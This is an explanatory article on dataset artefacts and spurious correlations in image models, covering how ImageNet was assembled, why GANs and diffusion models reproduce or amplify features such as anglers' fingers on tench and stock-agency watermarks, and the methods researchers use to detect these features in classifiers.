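# Dataset artefacts and spurious correlations in generative image models

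## What an image generator learns from labelled pictures

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Some generators work from a sentence. Class-conditional generators take a category label, such as "goldfish", and some random numbers, and return an image meant to belong to that category. The program learns the category only from the pictures that somebody labelled "goldfish", and those pictures also contain tanks, hands and sometimes a photo agency's watermark.

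A dataset artefact is a feature of training images that comes from how people took, processed or published them, such as a watermark, frame or ruler. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and a feature that isn't part of what the label names. For example, a collection of photographs of anglers holding their catch links the label "fish" with hands. Both kinds of feature appear in generated images, usually because the generator is doing what it was trained to do. Its task is to match the training photographs, including how often they show hands around fish.

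### How ImageNet came about

Many of the best-known cases involve ImageNet, a dataset of web photographs sorted into categories. The usual version has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images. Its makers searched for images first and checked them afterwards. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes this as the usual way to build a large labelled image set. To collect pictures of violins, for example, one searches for "violin", "fiddle" or "orchestra", then pays people to look through the results. The search for "orchestra" finds violins along with many music stands.

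*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the pictures were collected and labelled. The category names came from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For each category, the team sent the synonyms to several search engines. Since an engine returns at most about a thousand pictures per query, they added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and marked every picture that contained the object. The team told them to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. A picture was included if enough workers agreed,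 and the team set the threshold separately for each category, because it takes more votes to identify a Burmese cat reliably than a cat. The team later checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels.

That figure is impressive, but it measures something narrow, because the search query had already fixed the label before any worker saw the picture, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. Workers could accept or reject "whippet", but they could not propose a better label and did not know what the other 999 categories were. Tsipras and colleagues showed new workers 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested several candidate labels for each, one label at a time. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

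Workers' checks also changed which pictures got into ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet from a collection of 400 million captioned web images, choosing pictures by caption alone. In almost two-thirds of the categories, their pictures resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's do. They attribute the difference to workers seeing the whole picture, which tends to make them accept typical pictures and reject unusual ones. A later remake of ImageNet's test set supports this explanation. It comes in three versions that differ in how strongly workers agreed, and the pictures are more uniform in the version with the most agreement than in the version with the least. If a typical photograph of some kind of fish includes the person who caught it, this kind of filtering could well increase the share of such photographs.

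A labelled dataset contains pictures that a search engine returned and several annotators approved, so it does not give a fair sample of pictures of a thing. Researchers write p_data(x|y) for the distribution of pictures x given the label y. This notation obscures the selection a little, and it is safest to read it as the distribution of pictures filed under y.

### What the training asks for

A class-conditional generator defines a distribution, p_gen(x|y), over the pictures it produces for label y. Training aims to make p_gen(x|y) match p_data(x|y). Nearly all cases in this field use one of two methods.

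A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random numbers z and a label y into an image. The discriminator D receives an image with its label and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the image is real. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, write the quantity at stake, averaged over labels, as

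E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))]

where the first average runs over real pictures and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_gen).

Suppose 70 of 100 training pictures of a fish show hands, and a half-trained generator draws hands in only 40% of its fish pictures. A discriminator that uses only the presence of hands, and receives real and generated pictures equally often, should rate a picture with hands as real with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. Without hands, the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 33%. The generator can remove this clue only by drawing hands more often. At 70%, both probabilities are one half, and the generator has nothing further to gain from adding hands. The formula is the same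 for hands as for any part of the fish. In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) proved for their own variant of the method that the best possible generator samples exactly from the distribution of training images given the label.

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise ε that has been mixed into a real picture x₀. In the notation of *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026), with x for the image, the mixture at step t is √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, where ᾱₜ shrinks as the noise increases. The network receives the mixture, the step and the label, and the penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. The best prediction is an average over all the training pictures that could have produced the mixture. If a pale smudge below a fish was usually a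 set of fingers in those pictures, the best prediction leans towards fingers. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in many steps.

Most diffusion models use a sampling setting called guidance. The network learns to predict both with and without the label, and at each step the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions by a factor w. This makes images fit the label more clearly and vary less. Guidance is not part of the training objective, but it considerably affects how often hands appear.

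### Attribute rates

The attribute rate is the share of images under a label that show a given feature, written p_data(a|y) for the training set and p_gen(a|y) for the generator. In the fish example, p_data(hands|fish) is 0.7, so a perfect generator draws hands in 70% of its fish images, which is called reproduction. A rate of 85% is amplification, because the generator has tied hands to the label more tightly than the data do, and a rate of 50% is attenuation. When a feature is rare under its label, amplification lowers its rate. For example, a generator that reduces the rate from 5% to 1% has strengthened the link between the label and what is usual for it.

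Estimates of how often a generator produces a feature are subject to both chance and counting errors. If the true rate is 70%, the count in 100 images typically varies by four or five either way, so a count of 66 is not good evidence that the rate differs from 70%. The same classifier should measure both the generated and the training images, because its errors can distort the comparison. Nam and colleagues trained BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN, on bird pictures in which 5.03% of the waterbirds appear against land. An automatic classifier found land behind 5.52% of the generated waterbirds and 8.72% of the training ones. By this measure, the generator had made the exception rarer, amplifying the link between waterbirds and water. Comparing 5.52% with the true 5.03% would have suggested a slight attenuation instead.

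Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) point out in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that models learn to fit their training data, so they should reproduce its rates rather than amplify them. Text-to-image generators seem to amplify these rates partly because people write prompts differently from the training captions, which leads researchers to compare the output with the wrong subset of the data. This cannot explain amplification in a class-conditional generator, which is given the same labels in use as in training.

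GANs can amplify imbalances in their training data. In another experiment by Nam and colleagues, handwritten digits came in two colours, and the colour was at odds with the label in 20% of the training images. Their GAN produced the unusual colour in 0.16% of its output. Two studies report similar amplification in StyleGAN2, used without labels. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that the output was consistently more imbalanced than the training data, and *GELDA* (2023) reports that the majority feature became more common in almost every category of dog and face attributes. A later section covers measured rates for faces. A commonly suspected cause is mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to drop the rarer kinds of picture.

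In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found much smaller shifts in diffusion models trained without labels or guidance. On clothing photographs, features that are fairly clearly present or absent, such as stripes or denim, shifted by about one percentage point on average. Graded features such as "loose" or "tight" shifted by nearly five, but part of that comes from the measurement. A classifier has to set a cutoff on a graded scale, and when many pictures lie near the cutoff, a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. BigGAN shifted considerably more than the large diffusion model, although the two scored about the same for image quality.

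In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on several datasets, including one of digits whose background colour matched their class 90% of the time, and then varied only the sampling settings. Samples from the same trained network showed the correlation less often than the training data when guidance was weak or denoising steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong or steps were many. The researchers suggest that guidance has this effect because it pulls samples towards the average member of the class, which usually has the matching background.

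Suppose hands appear in 70% of the fish pictures but in 10% of the whole dataset, and nothing else sets the fish pictures apart. Guidance with w = 1 then roughly amounts to squaring each rate under the label and dividing by the rate in the whole dataset. That gives 0.49 / 0.1 = 4.9 for hands and 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1 for no hands, so hands take 98% of the total. Real samplers follow this arithmetic only loosely, but a modest guidance setting can make a common feature nearly universal. A reported rate for a model is therefore incomplete without a description of how the images were sampled.

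### Four ways in

Unwanted features reach a generator by several routes, and the remedy depends on the route.

The most familiar artefact is a co-occurring object, one that is really in the scene alongside the labelled object. The best-known example is anglers' fingers in pictures of fish. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of their ImageNet pictures contained objects from at least two categories. Their most telling example is the pickelhaube, a spiked Prussian helmet that tends to appear with a military uniform. The uniform has its own ImageNet category and takes up more of the picture. In nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one.

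A mark laid over a picture is different, because it was never in front of the camera. Many ImageNet pictures in the category "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), the watermark is generally in the centre, and there is often a web domain or timestamp in the bottom right corner. The watermarked pictures seem likely to have come from Chinese search queries, but this is a guess. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random characters onto 998 clean pictures and ran them through 20 ImageNet classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Chinese characters raised the score for "carton", but also for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with writing. Latin letters raised the score for categories where text is normal,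 such as "web site" and "book jacket". These results are about classifiers, but they show that the marks are regular enough for a network to learn, and a generator trained on the same cartons is exposed to the same regularity.

Sometimes the label is wrong. Shirali and Hardt give the example of "cougar", which WordNet also lists as "puma". On the web "puma" mostly means a brand, so a search for the word alone returns pictures of the brand rather than the cat. A worker would catch that error, but is much less likely to catch a rifle filed under "assault rifle". ImageNet has both categories, just as it has both "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". The five errors in 1,500 are consistent with the 40% of pictures that have a rival label, because a worker can correctly answer yes to "does this contain a rifle?" when the picture belongs in the other category. A generator trained on mixed categories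 will produce mixtures, and these will contain no extra object or mark that reveals the problem.

The labelled object may also fill only a small part of the image. Russakovsky and colleagues report that in the average ImageNet category, one instance of the object covers 35.8% of the image, and in the 537 categories with the smallest objects, the average is 24.1%. In a companion dataset for locating objects, a flower pot covers 8.1%. The diffusion penalty adds up squared errors over the whole image, so a network can do rather well on flower pots by getting the plant and the windowsill right. It would then probably generate plausible surroundings and a poor pot, even if the label is correct and the surroundings vary.

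These routes overlap. The pickelhaube is small and also appears alongside other things, and a shop's photograph of a carton may have both a watermark and a standard white background.

### Flaws of the network, and copied pictures

Generated images also contain architecture artefacts, which are flaws that appear in no training picture and come from the network's design or training. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) mentions the blurry faces that Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, tends to produce, and warns against treating them as a lasting feature, since a later model may not have them. This suggests a way to test where a feature comes from, by looking for it in the training pictures and then training a different kind of network on the same pictures. A watermark should still appear in the new network's images, while a characteristic blur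 should not. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) builds the distinction into its method, listing backgrounds and co-occurring objects in real images separately from the artefacts that synthesis adds. Amplification is harder to classify because it has both causes. When a generator shows hands more often than its training pictures do, it learned the hands from the data, but the excess comes from the network or the sampler.

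A generator memorises when it reproduces a particular training image exactly or almost exactly. If 70% of the fish pictures in a training set show hands, a generator that only replayed those pictures at random would show hands at about the same rate, so a matching attribute rate cannot by itself rule out copying. Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation with scores that account for how much generated images differ from training images, and found no severe memorisation in models whose attribute rates stayed close to the data. A network can evidently learn how often a feature occurs without storing the pictures that contain it. Researchers do not all use the term in the same way, however. Sakurai and Yamanishi write that diffusion models "memorize" spurious correlations, by which they mean that the models learn a statistical link, and they make no claim about copied images.

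### Why the label seems to cause the hands

Nam and colleagues describe the situation with a graph whose three nodes are the label (the fish), the attribute (the hands) and the image. The fish and the hands each affect what the photograph looks like. The label is correlated with the hands but does not cause them. The correlation exists because people who catch a fish like to hold it up for the camera.

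A class-conditional generator takes only a label and a set of random numbers as inputs, so anything it has learned about hands must be controlled through those two. If the random numbers stay fixed and the label changes from "teapot" to "fish", hands become much more likely to appear. Since only the label changed, the label caused the hands by the ordinary standard of an experiment. That is true of the generator, but it would be a mistake to conclude the same about real fish. Nam and colleagues call the effect "spurious causality", and they worry most about users who see only the output and take its pattern for a fact about the world.

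Kocaoglu and colleagues use birds to illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on "blue" means selecting the blue birds from the existing pictures, which yields blue jays. Intervening means setting the colour to blue without changing the mix of species, which yields blue eagles as well. Someone who types "fish" into a generator usually wants an intervention, meaning a fish with everything else left open. But a generator trained on p_data(x|y) learns the conditional distribution, so it produces fish along with whatever usually appears with them in the training pictures.

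How much one can learn about the intervention from the pictures depends on what they show. In the invented example, 30 of the 100 pictures show a fish without hands, and one could give those pictures more weight. Sakurai and Yamanishi propose a similar correction, which assumes that every combination of label and attribute has a positive probability. If all 100 pictures showed hands, there would be no pictures without hands to give more weight. Kocaoglu and colleagues did generate combinations that never occurred in their training data, such as women with moustaches, but they had given their network a separate label for each attribute. A generator whose only label is "fish" has no label for hands that one could change.

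## Dumbbells with arms: pictures drawn from a classifier

A classifier does the reverse of a class-conditional generator's job, taking a picture and returning a score for each label. Both learn from the same kind of labelled photographs, so a classifier can pick up the same unwanted features. Researchers can turn what it has learned back into a picture.

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) wanted to check whether classifiers learn the features that matter, such as a fork's handle and two to four tines, and ignore those that don't, such as its colour and size. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier gave it a high score for a chosen label. The four pictures they published for "dumbbell" show dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have received a picture of a dumbbell without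 an arm holding it. The post doesn't mention a search through the training photographs, so this was a guess, though a plausible one.

### Climbing the class score

Researchers call the technique activation maximisation. It begins with an image x made of random noise. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for the chosen category k. The program then works out the gradient of that score, which is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the score would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the network's internal weights while the pictures stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes:

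x ← x + η · ∇f_k(x)

where η is a small step size. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the score becomes very high.

On its own, this nearly always produces fine speckle with no visible object. A classifier only learns to score photographs sensibly, and most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph, so many meaningless images get high scores. The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible. These are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier return the wrong label.

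The method therefore needs a constraint that keeps the picture natural-looking. Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. One way to impose such a constraint is to maximise f_k(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for pictures with unnatural statistics and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Other versions blur the image every few steps or shift it at random, which removes speckle but keeps larger shapes. A stronger constraint is to adjust the input of a trained image generator instead of the pixels, because the generator's output always looks somewhat like a photograph. All of these constraints make the picture easier to read, but they also add something that didn't come from the classifier.

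These pictures also don't show how often an attribute appears in a category. Suppose 7% of the photographs in one category carry a certain watermark, against 0.1% of all photographs. For an ideal classifier with no other evidence, seeing the watermark makes that category 0.07 / 0.001 = 70 times as likely as it was before. A class-conditional generator that matched its training data would draw the watermark 7% of the time. Activation maximisation might draw it every time, because it maximises the score instead of producing a typical picture. The arms on the dumbbells are evidence that arms are more common with dumbbells than elsewhere, but they don't show that dumbbells always come with arms.

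### Fences and sunglasses

Researchers later used the method to look for oddities in ImageNet itself. They drew pictures from Inception V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 steps at each of three resolutions, and picked out the ones that contained something unexpected. The picture for "fence" showed the regular pattern of a fence with people behind it. The researchers then went through the category's 1,300 training photographs and found a few scenes of people confined behind fences. This is to be expected from the arithmetic above, since such scenes are presumably much rarer in other categories.

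The picture for "sunglass" was a tangle of glasses, body parts and reflected landscapes, which the researchers at first took for deserts. The training photographs for this category lean heavily towards close-ups of sunglasses that also show the surrounding landscape or the photographer. The reflections therefore came from the dataset, but the researchers had imagined the deserts, and they could only find this out by checking the training photographs. Because they chose the pictures by hand, the two examples don't show how many of the 1,000 categories have a similar problem.

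### Whether a drawing works like a photograph

The network's activations give a further reason for doubt. If a picture optimised for "cat" reveals how a classifier recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on Inception V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by optimised pictures with those caused by photographs, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

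They also proved a general limit on how well a function's extremes can predict its other values. Suppose we know a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For any rule that predicts the other values from this information, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network. It is a worst-case result, and real classifiers may well be easier to predict than the functions in the proof. Still, the picture with the highest score is a poor basis for predicting the scores of ordinary pictures.

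Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring but advise against using it to confirm anything. That seems right for the dumbbells. The arms are a good reason to look through the training photographs, or to test how the classifier labels a picture of an arm without a dumbbell.

### Fingertips as evidence for a fish

Another approach examines patches of real photographs instead of drawing new pictures. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet that scores each small patch of a photograph separately and averages the results. In the largest version, a patch measures 33 by 33 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. Because the final score is an average of the patch scores, a heat map of those scores shows exactly where the evidence came from.

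They then searched the test photographs for the highest-scoring patches in each category. For "tench", a large fish, these were often fingers in front of a greenish background. They found that people in tench photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy. The patches are pieces of real photographs, so nobody has to interpret a distorted drawing, and each patch's contribution is simply added to the category's score.

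This evidence is limited because a BagNet patch is usually too small to contain a whole fish, and a classifier that combines information from the entire picture might depend less on fingers. Still, BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, so small details evidently help a lot in classifying ImageNet pictures. Brendel and Bethge also covered up the patches that BagNet's heat maps ranked highest and gave the pictures to four ordinary networks. This reduced the networks' confidence in their original label more than covering patches chosen by methods that inspect those networks directly. The deeper networks were less affected. These results make it likely that ordinary classifiers use the fingers too, but the experiment didn't examine the tench separately.

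Later models have their own associations with tench. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on 100 ImageNet categories. Llama 3.2 recognised tench 22 percentage points more often in pictures with reeds than in pictures without, and a fishing rod made a difference of 18 points for LLaVA 1.6. GPT-4 proposed the 32 features tested for each category, so the study could not detect the effect of any feature missing from that list.

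### Changing a real photograph

Activation maximisation can also start from a photograph. The result is a visual counterfactual, which shows what would have to change in the picture for the classifier to return a different label. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, take a photograph x₀ and a target label k and look for the image x that maximises

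log p(k|x), subject to (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all pixel values and ε is the budget for changes. The exponent of 1.5 is a compromise. With an exponent of 1, the changes fell on a few pixels, which took on garish colours, and with 2 they spread across the background.

The method needs an adversarially robust classifier, one trained on deliberately perturbed pictures so that tiny changes no longer fool it. With an ordinary network, the search reached high confidence without changing the picture in any way that meant something to a viewer. The robust network was less accurate, labelling 57.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. A feature in these pictures is therefore initially evidence only about a classifier that few people would choose to use, and one has to check that other classifiers share it.

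When the researchers changed photographs of other things, such as a bell pepper, towards "granny smith", marks resembling text kept appearing. Hardly any of the category's training photographs contain text, so the researchers suspected watermarks, which they found in 90 of the 1,300. Of those 90, 53 came from the stock agency iStockphoto. They then stamped an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark onto the test photographs and ran several classifiers. Of the photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled "granny smith", 90.3% belonged to that category without the watermark and 53.2% with it. For a stronger classifier, trained with a much larger private collection, the figure fell from 90.3% to 68.3%.

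These drops look dramatic partly because the category is small. The percentages are consistent with a test containing 30 Granny Smith photographs, in which the ResNet-50's false alarms rose from 3 to 22. The test covered a thousand categories, so the watermark caused the classifier to mislabel very few pictures as apples. Those pictures probably already looked a little like one. But the effect is real, it appears in classifiers that were not used in the drawing, and it comes from a mark on about 4% of the category's training photographs.

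Sharks gave a similar result. When the starting image was a photograph of a coral reef, the target "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, while "white shark" produced a grid and no shark. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the photographer. For "tench", the counterfactuals added human features, which agrees with BagNet's use of fingertips as evidence for that class.

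### Testing the feature without the object

People use context too, so a classifier isn't necessarily wrong to be a little more confident about a hummingbird when it is next to a bird feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) call a feature harmful if it is enough by itself to produce the label, as when a classifier labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". They looked for such features across all of ImageNet.

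Their robust classifier describes each picture by 2,048 numbers just before it computes the class scores. To get the score for one category, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The researchers collected these weighted numbers for all training pictures in a category and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pictures differ most. The score can then be written as

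f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l. Many directions correspond to a recognisable subgroup. One of the directions for "hummingbird" picks out pictures with a feeder, which is visible in 15% of the category's training photographs. For each direction, they drew a picture by activation maximisation, starting from plain grey and raising only α_l.

A person then looked at ten drawings per category, each next to the five training photographs with the highest α_l, and flagged a direction if both the drawing and the photographs mainly pointed to something other than the object. Reviewing all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230 categories remained.

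To test this interpretation of the drawings, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. They gathered 75 for each of 100 features, mostly from OpenImages, a collection of nine million pictures, and named the set Spurious ImageNet. The classifier labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". It labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a category for bees.

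They scored each classifier by how well its probabilities separate these photographs from real members of the category. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a photograph of a real hummingbird gets a higher probability for "hummingbird" than one of a feeder without a bird. The scores were then averaged over the 100 categories. A perfect classifier would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, scored 0.803, so the picture without the object got the higher probability in about a fifth of the comparisons. The same design scored 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. A likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own labels in the larger version, so the network is trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas.

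These scores are useful for comparing classifiers, but they don't measure how often a classifier would mistake a garden feeder for a hummingbird, because the collection only includes photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled. The robust network's score of 0.630 probably looks worse than it should, because that network was one of the four and also ranked the candidates.

Once the harmful directions are known, the network can be repaired without retraining. Whenever a flagged α_l is positive, the program sets it to zero. This raised the robust network's score to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For networks that had trained on larger collections, the gain in score was usually less than 0.01.

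Watermarks allow an even more direct test, because one can add them to any picture. Bykov and colleagues, whose stamped Chinese characters raised the score for "carton", found that up to 285 of the 1,000 categories in GoogLeNet, an older classifier, were sensitive to the characters. Some categories scored lower when the characters were present. The sensitivity can also carry over when people reuse a network for another task. The researchers retrained only the last layer of DenseNet-161 on a different dataset of 256 categories. Leaving out the 0.5% of internal features that reacted most to the characters made the new categories much less sensitive to them, and leaving out up to 10% caused no significant loss of accuracy.

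### Diffusion models as the artist

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used diffusion models to draw the pictures. The pictures then look like photographs from the start, and the classifier no longer has to be robust. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no randomness during denoising, so the starting noise and the encoded prompt completely determine the picture. The method can then pass the gradient of the classifier's score back through all the denoising steps and use it to adjust the noise and the encoded prompt instead of the pixels.

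They used this to check some of the directions from Spurious ImageNet. Starting from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, they raised one of the directions for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the classifier returned "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still in plain view and no part of a shark was visible. So this category is linked to a kind of water as well as to cages. In photographs of fiddler crabs, adding or removing sand changed the classifier's confidence considerably while the crab stayed almost the same.

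Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for words instead. A language model fills in the blanks of a prompt, Stable Diffusion draws the picture, and the classifier's score determines how the blanks should change. They tested this on 30 ImageNet categories, with 100 pictures each. In the 15 categories where annotators had marked the classifier's main features as spurious, an average of 63 pictures out of 100 got the intended label, against 43 when the prompt was just the category's name. In the other 15, the optimised prompts barely helped, with 88 against 86. It makes sense that the object's name falls short where the classifier relies on the surroundings. For "dog sled", for example, none of the five strongest features included a sled. But the results varied so much between categories that the gap of 20 is only suggestive.

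Realistic pictures bring back the problem of the added constraint and make it harder to notice. Stable Diffusion also learned from web photographs and may well tend to draw dumbbells with arms itself, so an arm in one of its pictures could come from either the classifier or Stable Diffusion. The DEXTER team tested for interference by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger", and the search still found features of the right category. This rules out some dependence on the starting point, but it doesn't show which network is responsible for an object that both associate with the label. A photograph of the object alone, as in Spurious ImageNet, is still better evidence on that question than a generated picture.

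The most recent version, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses only the probabilities that a classifier returns, which is all that a customer of a commercial service might get. A diffusion model draws a picture from a short prompt, one language model comments on whether the probability went up or down, and another rewrites the prompt. This repeats for up to 1,000 rounds. On a dataset with a known bias, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, the search produced "water" and "branch". On ImageNet, pictures of water, waves and marine animals often triggered "snorkel" in a ResNet-50, and scenes of typing triggered "space bar" in another network whether or not the key was visible.

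The search failed for "howler monkey". Many photographs in that category have dense foliage in the background, and the classifier seems to respond to fine leaf textures that are hard to describe. Changing the prompt hardly changed the probability, so the language models got no useful feedback and the search oscillated without converging.

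## Fish with human fingers: BigGAN trained on ImageNet

A class-conditional generator produces images of a category directly, without working backwards from a classifier's score. In July 2020 Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, used the image-making website Artbreeder to generate images with a version of BigGAN trained on ImageNet. She published four images for each of several categories.

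All four images for "tench" show a white man holding something green and speckled. Some of the green shapes are textured like fish, but none has a clear head and tail, and the lower fins blend into many pink fingers. Shane remarked that the men were much more distinct than the fish. The images for "microphone" show human figures in dark, dramatic stage lighting. One may contain a microphone with a furry cover, or the fur may be someone's grey hair. For "football helmet", two images show bareheaded people and one shows someone wearing what looks like a metallic baseball cap. The fourth shows a cross between a helmet and a cartoon fish with buck teeth.

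### What went wrong with each label

The tench is a case of a co-occurring object. Shane, too, attributes the hands to trophy photographs, and counts support this. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check ImageNet's held-out test pictures of wild animals, 50 for each of 269 categories. People appear in 6.7% of these pictures overall, but in 24.6% of the fish pictures. The rate is 61.6% in a group of five fish categories that includes the tench and only about 8% in the other eleven, so the people evidently come with certain kinds of fish rather than with fish in general. The tench's own rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the group's.

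The main problem with "microphone" is probably size. Shane points out that the microphone is often a tiny part of the training picture, and she saw similar problems with "flute" and "oboe". But singers and stage lights also appear with microphones, so two of the routes overlap here. People are common under many other labels too. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found faces in more than half the pictures of 106 categories. The share ranges from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a saltwater fish that anglers apparently don't pose with.

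Shane suspects that wrong labels explain the football helmets. That is plausible, but correctly labelled photographs of players with their helmets under one arm would also teach the generator to draw bare heads. Deciding between the two explanations would require looking through the training pictures. Wrong labels are common elsewhere in ImageNet. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that the training pictures for "tiger cat" include tigers, which have their own category. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts rejected 48 of the 50 pictures for "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, and almost all of the 48 show pet ferrets indoors. If the training pictures are similar, a generator would draw convincing pet ferrets for this label, and most viewers would not notice the mistake.

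None of these three examples involves a mark laid over the picture, such as a watermark.

### How the label enters BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, built BigGAN by enlarging an existing GAN and training it on 2,048 pictures at a time, eight times as many as before. The version for images of 128 by 128 pixels takes a label and 120 random numbers. For each label, the generator learns a list of 128 numbers. The image then takes shape in a series of blocks, from coarse to fine, and each block receives the label's list along with 20 of the random numbers. From these, the block computes a gain g and a bias b for every feature it handles:

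new value = g · (h − μ)/σ + b

where h is the feature's current value, and μ and σ are its mean and spread across images. So the label acts by turning features up or down at every scale of the picture. If some of the features help to draw fingers, training can set the numbers for "tench" so that these features come out strongly.

The discriminator reduces the picture x to a list of features φ(x) and computes a score with two parts:

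D(x, y) = r(φ(x)) + e_y · φ(x)

The first part measures how real the picture looks under any label. The second compares the picture's features with e_y, a list of numbers that the discriminator learns for label y. Brock and colleagues say this pushes the generator towards pictures that match a learned prototype of the category. A useful prototype for the tench would include fingers, so a picture of a man holding a vague green shape could score rather well.

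The men came out better than the fish, although Brock and colleagues list human faces and crowds among the things BigGAN draws badly. BigGAN did best on dogs, which make up a large part of ImageNet and differ mainly in texture. The tench images partly fit that pattern, since the speckled skin came out better than the arrangement of head, fins and tail. The amount of training material may also matter, as *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* counted about 243,000 pictures with faces, while a typical category has about 1,300 training pictures.

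The men are probably not copies of particular anglers. Brock and colleagues compared some of BigGAN's images with the closest training pictures, measured by pixels and by classifier features, and found them visibly different. When they changed the label but kept the random numbers fixed, the pose often stayed the same. The random numbers seem to control much of the layout, and the label determines what fills it.

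### Truncation and the most typical picture

During training, each random number comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. Truncation, an optional step when making images, redraws every number outside a chosen range around zero. It makes individual images look better but reduces their variety. As the range shrinks, the images for a label converge on a single typical one.

Two scores show the trade-off. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently, and for a class-conditional generator it doesn't penalise a lack of variety. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones in a classifier's feature space. Lower is better, and a lack of variety raises it. Without truncation, BigGAN had an Inception Score of 98.8 and an FID of 8.7 at 128 by 128 pixels. At the truncation setting with the highest Inception Score,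 it had an Inception Score of 206 and an FID of 25. Real photographs score about 166 on the Inception Score, so the classifier recognised heavily truncated images more confidently than photographs. For a label like "tench", the fingers could account for part of that confidence.

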